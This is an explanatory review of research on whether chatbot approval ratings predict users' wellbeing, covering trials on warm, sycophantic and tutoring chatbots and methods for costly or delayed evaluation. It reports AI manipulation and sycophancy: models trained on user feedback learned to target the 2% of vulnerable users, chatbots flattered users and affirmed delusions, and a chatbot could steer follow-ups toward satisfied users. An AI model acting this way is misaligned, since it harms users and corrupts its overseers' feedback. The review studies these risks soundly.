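A longer trial compared users' approval with their wellbeing more directly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. The researchers found a direction v in the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to this behaviour. They could then adjust its strength while the model was running:

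new activations = old activations + λv

The researchers made five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal (λ = −1) to very warm (λ = 1). In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship (λ above 0) with those that avoided one (λ below 0). Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

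| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warm versions lost most of their lead because users' ratings of them fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. At that rate, the lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, although the trend might have levelled off first. A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would overestimate the warm versions' lasting advantage nearly threefold. This error comes from the difference between early and late approval, and doesn't account for any effects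 on wellbeing.

Users' sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, rose over the month, especially with the warm versions. For 23% of participants, sadness increased while their liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. However, the pattern doesn't amount to a diagnosis of dependence, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

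A month with a warm chatbot neither helped nor harmed the average user's emotional health much, compared with a month with a cold one (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The topic mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people assigned to political ones. This may be a missed benefit rather than a harm, because compared with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-conversation and month-long studies.

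These two trials provide good evidence that how much people trust and like a chatbot is a poor predictor of their later wellbeing. Their evidence that the chatbots people like most make them worse off is much weaker.

People's feelings about a chatbot also change because they get used to it. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. A company that added memory and then saw its users' ratings change could wrongly attribute the change to memory.

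### Loneliness and heavy use

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People using the voice versions at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users.

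The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The amount of use was not randomised, because participants decided how long to talk. The result may therefore arise because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

Surveys outside the trials also report correlations, which can't settle whether chatbots cause loneliness. A study described by 404 Media questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), Stanford researchers found poorer wellbeing among people with few friends who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

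In a randomised trial, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had some first-year students text every day with a chatbot that behaved like an ideal friend and others with a randomly chosen student. Petrova (2026) reports that texting a person reduced loneliness over time, but texting the chatbot didn't. Metko adds that a chatbot may still be useful to someone who needs an immediate lift in mood. A company that measured mood after each conversation would therefore record a success and could miss that the students were as lonely as before.

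### Users who benefited

Some trials have found substantial benefits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot for people who have symptoms of depression or anxiety, or who are at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 210 adults to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, and the difference remained after eight weeks. Users also rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

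In this trial, users liked the chatbot and their health improved, so approval and later benefit can go together. The trial differed from those of general chatbots in that the participants had symptoms that could improve, the researchers had trained Therabot on therapy conversations written with expert help, and the comparison group received no treatment while it waited. Waiting-list comparisons tend to produce larger effects than comparisons with another activity, such as the hobby conversation in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues.

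Ordinary companion chatbots also appear to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found that people felt less lonely after talking to one, about as much as after talking to another person, and that this relief recurred every day for a week. PsyPost reports a similar conclusion about Replika, a popular companion app. These findings are compatible with the student trial, because a chatbot can repeatedly relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is in general.

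The benefits may depend on users' other relationships. Denton and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots improved long-term wellbeing for people who already had moderate social networks. They also describe how practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make someone more confident when they have it with a person.

### Agreement and other people

Sycophancy is a useful test of approval as a training signal, because it pleases the user at once while any harm comes later and may fall on someone else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of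 these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed their actions and the other disapproved. The table shows how the endorsing version changed their answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one.

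| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| How much they felt in the right | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

Training on either of the last two ratings would favour the version that made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. But participants reported these intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked what they later did. Repairing a relationship also isn't always in the user's interest, since the other person might have been a bully.

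Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, so it is also hard to tell whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as mild approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did include a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They instructed GPT-4o to produce sycophantic answers, and used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral ones. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the criticism, though the questions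 differed between the two experiments.

The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. It assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group reported the following:

- They were less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations.
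- They were more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family, by 0.19 standard deviations.
- They spent about as much time with other people, and their general mood was no different.

The researchers suggest that people's social satisfaction fell because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. The gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot was 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis supports this explanation but can't prove it, because the researchers did not vary the gap directly. The result also needs repeating because they had planned social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome.

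In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

These two experiments are the best evidence here that users can approve of a chatbot that is worse for them. People preferred the sycophantic version, which left users less satisfied with their social lives over three weeks. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had chosen a version and then used it, because that would show whether those who most like a sycophantic chatbot are also the ones it harms.

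Records of real use suggest a similar conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could weaken a user's grasp of reality or control over their own choices. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

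Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues say this possibly suggests a tension between short-term preferences and long-term empowerment. They studied the conversations but not what happened to the users afterwards, so they could not tell whether a person who sent a message that Claude wrote had lost a chance to work out what they think or had just saved time.

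### When the later outcome is skill

Chatbots can affect people's work as well as their mood. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading. AI help improved people's results while they had it. But when they had to work alone after only about ten minutes with the AI, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had help.

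An experiment in a Turkish high school shows that students may not notice such a loss. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. They then took an exam without help.

| Version | Practice score | Exam score |
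|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Both columns compare students who used AI with students who had none. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so if a developer had asked them to rate it after practice, their ratings would not have shown the harm.

Skill is much cheaper to measure than wellbeing, because a short test without AI can reveal a loss on the same day. A developer could run such tests on thousands of people to compare many versions of its chatbot. The results show that the harm depends on the design, since the tutoring version removed the harm. They don't show whether the loss lasts, because both teams tested people soon after the help ended.

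### Does training on approval cause the problem?

The trials of warmth and sycophancy provide very little evidence about what causes these behaviours, because the researchers produced them with instructions or by changing a model's activations, not by training it on users' approval. The trials can still show what happens to people who use a sycophantic chatbot.

Anderson and colleagues argue that preference training is the cause, because people who rate single answers reward whatever feels supportive in the moment. Businesses strengthen this tendency when they aim for retention or charge by use, even if the user would be better off talking to the chatbot less.

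Several findings fit this argument about incentives. Users in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers more highly, so a reward model trained to predict those ratings would score such answers higher. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their steered model at λ = 0.28, not far from the 0.5 setting that users found most appealing. But companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

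Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters preferred. Optimising against a reward model trained on such preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so optimising for approval can't be its only cause.

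Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. An average over all users could easily miss this behaviour. However, the simulated users were also language models, which may reward things that real people wouldn't.

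OpenAI's update is the best evidence from a real product, because the company added a signal from users' ratings and the model became more sycophantic. But OpenAI also changed several other things, including how the model used memory. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

Training on approval probably makes chatbots more sycophantic, but no study has directly tested whether it also lowers users' later wellbeing. A researcher would need to train two copies of a model, one with immediate ratings and one without, then randomly assign people to use each copy and follow them for months. Denton and colleagues want developers to train for longer-term outcomes, but they also say that current training is not the only cause of the risks they describe. For example, a chatbot that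 never flattered anyone could still weaken a student's skills by doing the homework.

### How large the effects are

In the trials of general chatbots, lasting effects on overall wellbeing were small or undetectable. The estimates by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues are all within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. The 0.20 drop in social satisfaction is larger, but Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support could do the most damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Everyday conversations would probably have less effect.

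People's ratings of an adviser are a poor measure of its influence on them, whether that influence is good or bad. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a real donation decision with a chatbot or another person, or make it without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted advice less if they believed it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

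But the trials of general chatbots could underestimate the harm. They lasted at most four weeks, with less than half an hour of conversation a day, while some people talk to chatbots for hours. Some effects take time to appear. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a single conversation had no effect on emotional health a month later, whatever the topic, and emotional and political conversations differed in their effects only with repeated use. A year of use might produce a larger effect, or people might lose interest, as they began to do with the warm versions.

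Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. In two of the trials, researchers looked for signs of this and found none. Luettgau and colleagues found that symptoms of depression or anxiety got clearly worse for about 6–8% of people in every group, including those who had talked about hobbies. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weaker social ties.

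These checks can detect a harm that affects one person in ten, but not one in a thousand. If a chatbot left one user in a thousand a full standard deviation worse off, the average would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations, and a trial comparing averages would need almost 16 million people per version to detect it. For harms this rare, researchers rely mostly on individual cases. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of people, some of them later hospitalized, who stopped sleeping and lost touch with reality over days or weeks while a chatbot kept affirming their ideas. Such reports can reveal a danger that trials would miss, but they can't show how common it is or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

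## Choosing when to pay for a true evaluation

A chatbot company that can afford to follow up with a few hundred users a month has to decide whom to ask, about which versions of the chatbot, and when to stop asking. Researchers have studied how a learning system could make these decisions and manage its query budget itself.

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system receives its true reward in only a few episodes. In the simplest version, it can't choose which ones. In the other episodes it still observes everything except the reward, so it can learn how its environment works and which signals tend to accompany reward. Their example is an Atari game in which the system rarely receives its score directly, although the screen always shows it. A good system would learn to read the score from the screen. They also suggested harder variants, such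 as a game in which the system can change the displayed score without changing the real one.

Amodei and colleagues argued that this set-up removes the incentive to hide a mess under the rug. The user's pleased reaction is only evidence of the true reward, and hiding the mess makes that reaction less reliable as evidence without raising the reward. But the system has to know that a hidden mess is bad, and it may not know this if nobody looked under the rug in any of the few episodes with a true reward.

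In active reinforcement learning, the system can choose which rewards to observe. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, define the problem as follows. At each step, the learning system, or agent, chooses an action and also whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward for it. Its aim is to maximise

total = Σ (rₜ − c × iₜ)

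where rₜ is the reward at step t, and iₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that the agent never sees still count, so it can't avoid a penalty by not looking.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but standard learning methods don't account for that cost.

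### What a query is worth

Suppose a chatbot has two ways of answering a common question. Option A is worth 0.50 to the user each time. Option B is new and is worth either 0.80 or 0.30, with equal probability. Without more information, the company should choose B, because its expected value is 0.55. A perfect query would reveal B's true value, and the company would then keep B if it is worth 0.80 and go back to A if it is worth 0.30. The expected value with the query is (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65, so the query adds 0.10 per use.

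If the question will come up N more times, and D of those uses pass before the answer arrives, the query pays only if

0.10 × (N − D) > c

If a true evaluation costs 50 and returns its result immediately, the company needs more than 500 remaining uses to justify it. If the chatbot is used 1,000 times before the result arrives, the company needs more than 1,500. If a company replaces its chatbot every four months but waits six months for results, even a free evaluation would come too late to help that version.

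Real follow-ups are also noisy. Suppose a single interview is right about B only 60% of the time. After one unfavourable interview, the chance that B is the good kind falls from 50% to 40%, and its expected value falls to 0.50, the same as A's. The company still has no reason to switch to A, so the interview was worth nothing. Several interviews together are worth something if their errors are independent.

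| Interviews | Chance that the majority is right | Gain per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.012 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.038 |
| Perfect query | 100% | 0.100 |

Krueger and colleagues warn against greedy rules, under which an agent pays for an evaluation only if that evaluation alone is worth its cost. One more evaluation seldom changes which option looks best, so a greedy agent stops paying for them too early. Similarly, a company would never interview anyone if it required each interview to be worth its cost on its own.

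### Why standard learning methods never ask

Much of the work on active reinforcement learning concerns bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options of unknown value. Krueger and colleagues show that if the options' values stay fixed, the best strategy is to query for some number of steps and then never again. An agent that skips a query knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer, so if a query isn't worth making now, it won't be later.

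Having to pay for feedback makes the worst-case loss from learning grow faster. In an ordinary bandit problem with n steps, this loss grows in proportion to n^(1/2). When the agent must pay a fixed cost c each time it observes a reward, the loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the losses over a million steps are 1,000 and 10,000. The difference arises when two options are nearly equal. An ordinary agent loses very little by trying the slightly worse one, but an agent that pays for feedback loses c with every observation, however close the options are.

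Schulze and Evans explain why three common methods of exploration fail completely here:

- Optimism gives uncertain actions a bonus and then acts as if the resulting values were correct. An agent that already knows the values has no reason to pay for information.
- Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of values at random and acts as if those were correct, so it never pays either.
- An agent that learns from experience which actions score best finds that every action scores c less when it queries, so it learns to stop querying.

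In principle, an agent could calculate the best strategy by working backwards through every state of knowledge it might reach. For K options with yes-or-no rewards, there are on the order of n^(2K) such states, which for six options and 10,000 steps is about 10⁴⁸. Researchers therefore use approximations. In one by Krueger and colleagues, the agent pays for a query only if

c × m < α × L

Here m is a rough estimate of how many queries in a row the second-best option would need to overtake the best. L is the expected total loss if the agent commits to the current favourite for all remaining steps, and α is a number the designer adjusts. Because the rule accounts for the cost of a whole series of queries, it avoids the greedy agent's mistake. In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the best competing method, but it did reasonably well at both costs, while methods that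 ignored the cost sometimes did badly.

In tasks with many steps, some rewards aren't worth knowing at any price. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't improve any move. Krueger and colleagues therefore set the number of queries for each situation and action in proportion to

(episodes left × value of knowing the reward) / c

In a test with a long unavoidable path followed by a fork, agents using this formula did better than agents that queried everywhere. In a second test, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, agents using the formula queried too much and did worse, while never querying did remarkably well when queries were expensive. For a chatbot, the formula would mean following up on conversations where different advice could lead to different outcomes, such as whether to leave a job, and not on those where every version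 of the chatbot would give the same answer.

Schulze and Evans tried planning by simulation, in which the agent simulates many possible futures before each step and picks the choice that tends to turn out best. An existing planner that worked this way hardly ever queried. A query helps only if the agent later acts on the answer, and the planner's simulated futures were too haphazard for that, so queries looked worthless and the agent learned nothing. Schulze and Evans's own planner learns from the simulated answers within each simulation. With two options that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5, it came close to the best possible result when there were more than 15 steps. The existing planner did little better than choosing at random.

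The table compares the new planner with two simpler rules, and higher totals are better. In the second task, the agent has only one real choice, at the end of its path. In the third, the choice comes at the start and affects all the later rewards.

| Task | New planner | Query each action the first few times | Rule by Krueger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
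| Late choice, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early choice, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The planner lost on the last and largest task, which had ten states and 250 steps, because 200,000 simulations per step were no longer enough to find a good strategy. A conversation with a chatbot has vastly more possible states, so these algorithms are useful mainly for showing what a good strategy looks like. Krueger and colleagues also assume that the answer to a query arrives immediately.

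### Rewards that an agent can't always buy

Follow-up interviews aren't always possible, because users refuse, change their phone numbers or stop replying. Monitored Markov decision processes, a framework from 2024, account for this by adding a *monitor*, a process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent's actions can affect the monitor, for example when the agent has to fetch a human supervisor. When the monitor hides a reward, the agent receives a blank, which is different from a reward of zero.

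*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that has to press a button before it can see what two coins are worth. Until then, an optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value. The small coin is closer and each step carries a penalty, so the agent takes the small coin every time and never presses the button.

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three paths. One leads to a snake and one to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. The agent tries hard to observe each reward, then assumes the worst about any it hasn't seen, so it takes the gold even if the third path leads to the treasure.

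To judge how much effort is enough, the agent calculates the highest plausible chance p of seeing a reward after n failed attempts:

p = 1 − e^(−β/n)

β sets how confident the agent needs to be, and a value of 3 corresponds to about 95%. With that value, p is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. The agent sets aside some episodes for looking, and in these it favours actions with a high p.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which the agent does worse than it should grows at most in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that isn't permanently hidden. If one user in 20 answers a follow-up, learning could take 20 times as long as if everyone answered. They also show that no method can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ. In simulations, their agent beat the best earlier method on 43 of 48 tasks and tied on the other five. In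 one task, it learned the right behaviour even though the monitor, when switched on, showed the reward only one time in 20. It needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

A chatbot that assumed the worst, and so avoided any advice with unreported effects, could end up refusing to help with the most private problems, such as an affair or an addiction, because people may be least willing to report back on them.

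A learned model can sometimes predict the hidden rewards instead. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studied a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gains 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first experiment, it could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zeros kept checking at every step, and one that ignored them checked whenever it watered. A robot with a neural network that predicted the hidden rewards soon stopped checking and watered almost perfectly.

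In the second experiment, the robot received feedback only in the left half of the room, and it learned to water the plants in the right half about as well. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, and the robot lost 1 point for each one it watered. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often, because it had never received feedback on a cactus.

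The last experiment tested a remedy. The robot got feedback on both ordinary plants and cacti, but the right half of the room also contained unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each stage of training, they drew ten of them and improved the robot's behaviour using whichever gave the lowest score. The models' scores differ most for unfamiliar things, so this method makes the robot cautious around them. It watered one kind of unfamiliar plant a fifth as often as a robot with a single model did, and it watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

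Users who agree to a follow-up are like the left half of the room. A reward model fitted to their answers may work for everyone else, as it did for the ordinary plants. But if some kind of user never answers, such as people who have become too unwell to reply, the model could be as wrong about them as the robot was about cacti. The cautious method would help only if those users look unfamiliar to the models.

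### Bayesian optimisation

A company may not need to train a whole model on its expensive objective. It could use the objective to set a few important numbers, such as the strength λ of the warm behaviour that Kirk and colleagues adjusted, or the weight that training gives to users' ratings. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing such settings when each evaluation is expensive. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, report that Meta, Google, Pinterest and other companies use it to tune their online systems. It repeats four steps:

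1. Model: fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every possible setting x, the model gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
2. Acquisition function: use a formula to score how useful it would be to test each setting next.
3. Query: test the setting with the highest score.
4. Update: add the result to the data and refit the model.

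The method saves queries because it assumes that similar settings produce similar results. In a common form of the model, the correlation between the results at settings x and x′ is

exp(−(x − x′)² / 2θ²)

where θ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If θ is 0.5, results for warmth settings that are 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.61, and results for settings a full point apart have a correlation of 0.14. A trial at λ = 0 therefore gives a fair amount of information about λ = 0.5 but very little about λ = 1.

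The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, f*, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) × Φ(z) + σ(x) × φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Suppose the best version of a chatbot so far raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. A setting close to it has a predicted effect of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.01, and a setting further away has a predicted effect of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.04. The expected improvement is 0.004 for the first and 0.008 for the second. The method would test the second because, although its predicted effect is lower, it has a better chance of a large improvement.

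Expected improvement measures the benefit of only the next query, like the greedy rules that stop too early. It still gives the company a reason to start, because every uncertain setting has some chance of beating the current best. To decide when to stop, the company can do roughly what it did in the example with options A and B. It multiplies the expected improvement by the number of uses that remain after the wait and compares the result with the cost of the trial. Real trials are also noisy, so the company won't know f* exactly. Feng and colleagues use a version of the formula that allows for this.

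Bayesian optimisation works best with a modest number of settings, so it can't replace the training of a language model, which has billions of parameters. But it can work with few rounds of testing. Feng and colleagues say that slow online experiments often leave time for only two to four rounds, and that companies commonly test between 8 and 64 configurations in each.

Multi-fidelity versions of the method mix cheap measurements with expensive ones. Suppose a change's effects after one week and after one year have a correlation of ρ across settings. Even a perfect measurement of the one-week effect leaves the one-year effect with a variance of

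(1 − ρ²) × σ²

where σ² is the variance beforehand. If ρ is 0.8, the cheap test removes 64% of the variance, which shrinks the standard deviation by 40%. Adding more users to the one-week test can't reduce it any further. It therefore makes sense to use cheap tests to discard poor settings and save the year-long ones for settings that still look promising. The algorithm can make this choice by comparing how much each test is expected to help per unit of cost.

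A proxy can be useful even if it moves in the opposite direction from the true evaluation. At Bing, worse search results made people search more at first but visit less later, so a model that had learned this negative relationship could use early search counts to predict later visits. To train such a model, the company needs both measurements for at least some settings.

### Learning while the answer is on its way

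Feng and colleagues describe how Meta tunes its systems when the outcome takes weeks to measure. Relying on early results is risky there too. In one test of three versions of a retrieval system, the version that did best on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

Their solution is to run two kinds of experiment at the same time on separate groups of users. One long experiment, lasting two weeks, say, tests settings spread across the whole range. A series of short experiments, each lasting a few days, tests settings that Bayesian optimisation selects. The model learns from the long experiment how early effects relate to later ones, and uses this to predict the long-run effect of each setting in the short experiments.

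This design fits four rounds of short experiments into the two weeks that one long experiment takes. Running four long experiments in sequence would take eight weeks. Feng and colleagues report that in real use at Meta, the design cut the time required by more than 60% and found better settings.

For a six-month wellbeing outcome, four rounds would take two years in sequence and six months in parallel, but this saving would be harder to achieve than at Meta. The model has no six-month results to learn from until the long experiment ends, unless the company has some from earlier trials. Effects in Meta's example also settled within about a week, while effects on wellbeing may take far longer. The setting the method finally recommends may have had only a short test, so a careful company would run a long test before relying on it.

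Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to. It measures success by the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so the first full results for a new show take two months to arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that starts learning before the 60 days are over. A longer paper with the same title (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) adds theory and a test on the live service.

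The method uses complete listening records from past shows to estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on other days. For a new show, a Bayesian filter combines these patterns with the first few days of data to estimate the show's 60-day average and how uncertain that estimate is. It revises both as each day's data arrive.

Thompson sampling then chooses a show to recommend by drawing a random value for each one from the filter's distribution of plausible values and picking the highest. Suppose one show has an estimate of 3.0 days with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a newer one has an estimate of 2.7 days with a standard deviation of 0.6. The newer show would be recommended about a third of the time. Thompson sampling doesn't gather information as a separate step, and it doesn't need to here because every recommendation produces listening data.

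Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on 8.77 million listening records. People had listened on about 3 of the 60 days on average, including the day they discovered the show. After 10 days of data, the filter's predictions were already fairly accurate. The researchers compared four versions of the algorithm on a catalogue of 200 shows:

- One used only whether the listener came back the next day. It never stopped making poor recommendations at a high rate.
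- One waited for complete 60-day results. It did about as badly as the first until day 60, and then improved.
- One used the filter. It lost much less than either of these during the first 60 days.
- One received all 60 days of data immediately, which is impossible in practice. It did only slightly better than the version with the filter.

In a second simulation, a new show replaced the oldest one every day, so each show stayed in the catalogue for 60 days. The version that waited for full results did no better than the one that used next-day returns, and it never improved. By the time a show's full results arrived, the show had left the catalogue, as in the earlier example when N is no larger than D. The version with the filter lost less than half as much as either of the others.

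The filter's success depended on the records of past shows. When the researchers replaced the patterns from those records with an uninformative starting point, the method did about as badly as waiting for complete results. A company therefore has to wait for the full results on some earlier products before it can avoid the delay for new ones.

Spotify also tested the filter for two months, with hundreds of millions of users, on a part of its home page that suggests new podcasts. Zhang and colleagues report a substantial improvement, and Spotify now uses the method for its podcast recommendations. The live version ranked shows by predicted success and did not recommend uncertain shows to learn more about them. The test is therefore good evidence for using partial results, but it provides little evidence about Thompson sampling.

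The filter resembles a surrogate index, but it doesn't assume the early days capture everything, and the real 60-day results correct its predictions once they arrive. As in the GAIN and Netflix tests, the 60-day outcome includes the early days, so it is easier to predict than someone's life satisfaction a year from now.

### When the answer is out of date or never comes

All these methods need the relationship they are learning to stay the same until the answer arrives. In the example with options A and B, suppose there is a 10% chance each month that something, such as a change in who uses the chatbot, gives option B a new value, again 0.80 or 0.30 with equal chances. A perfect answer about B as it was six months ago then has a 77% chance of being right about B today, and the gain from the query falls from 0.10 to about 0.04 per use. After a little over 15 months, that chance drops below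 60% and the answer no longer helps. Asking more people doesn't fix this, because their answers would be just as old.

Letting an agent choose its own queries can bias the rewards it is trained on. If a company trains a chatbot only on the rewards it observes, and the chatbot can influence which users receive a follow-up, the chatbot could learn to steer follow-ups towards satisfied users. Having a separate program choose the users would reduce this risk. The problem does not arise under the definition by Krueger and colleagues, because unseen rewards count as much as seen ones and the agent gains nothing by asking only about its successes.

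Even a well-chosen sample can give a biased average. Suppose the program contacts users who seem distressed ten times as often as others because their answers are more informative. The average answer will make the chatbot look worse than it is unless the company gives each of those users a tenth of the weight it gives other users. The company also needs to contact some users from every group, because weighting can't correct for groups it never contacts.

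A query budget doesn't help if the true outcome arrives too late to use. A company can't use Bayesian optimisation to find the advice that leaves people best off in 20 years, or use a filter to learn the early signs of a good outcome it has never recorded. It can instead assume the worst, as the agent does with the hidden path, or rely on someone's judgement of the likely outcome.

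## Using judgement in place of waiting

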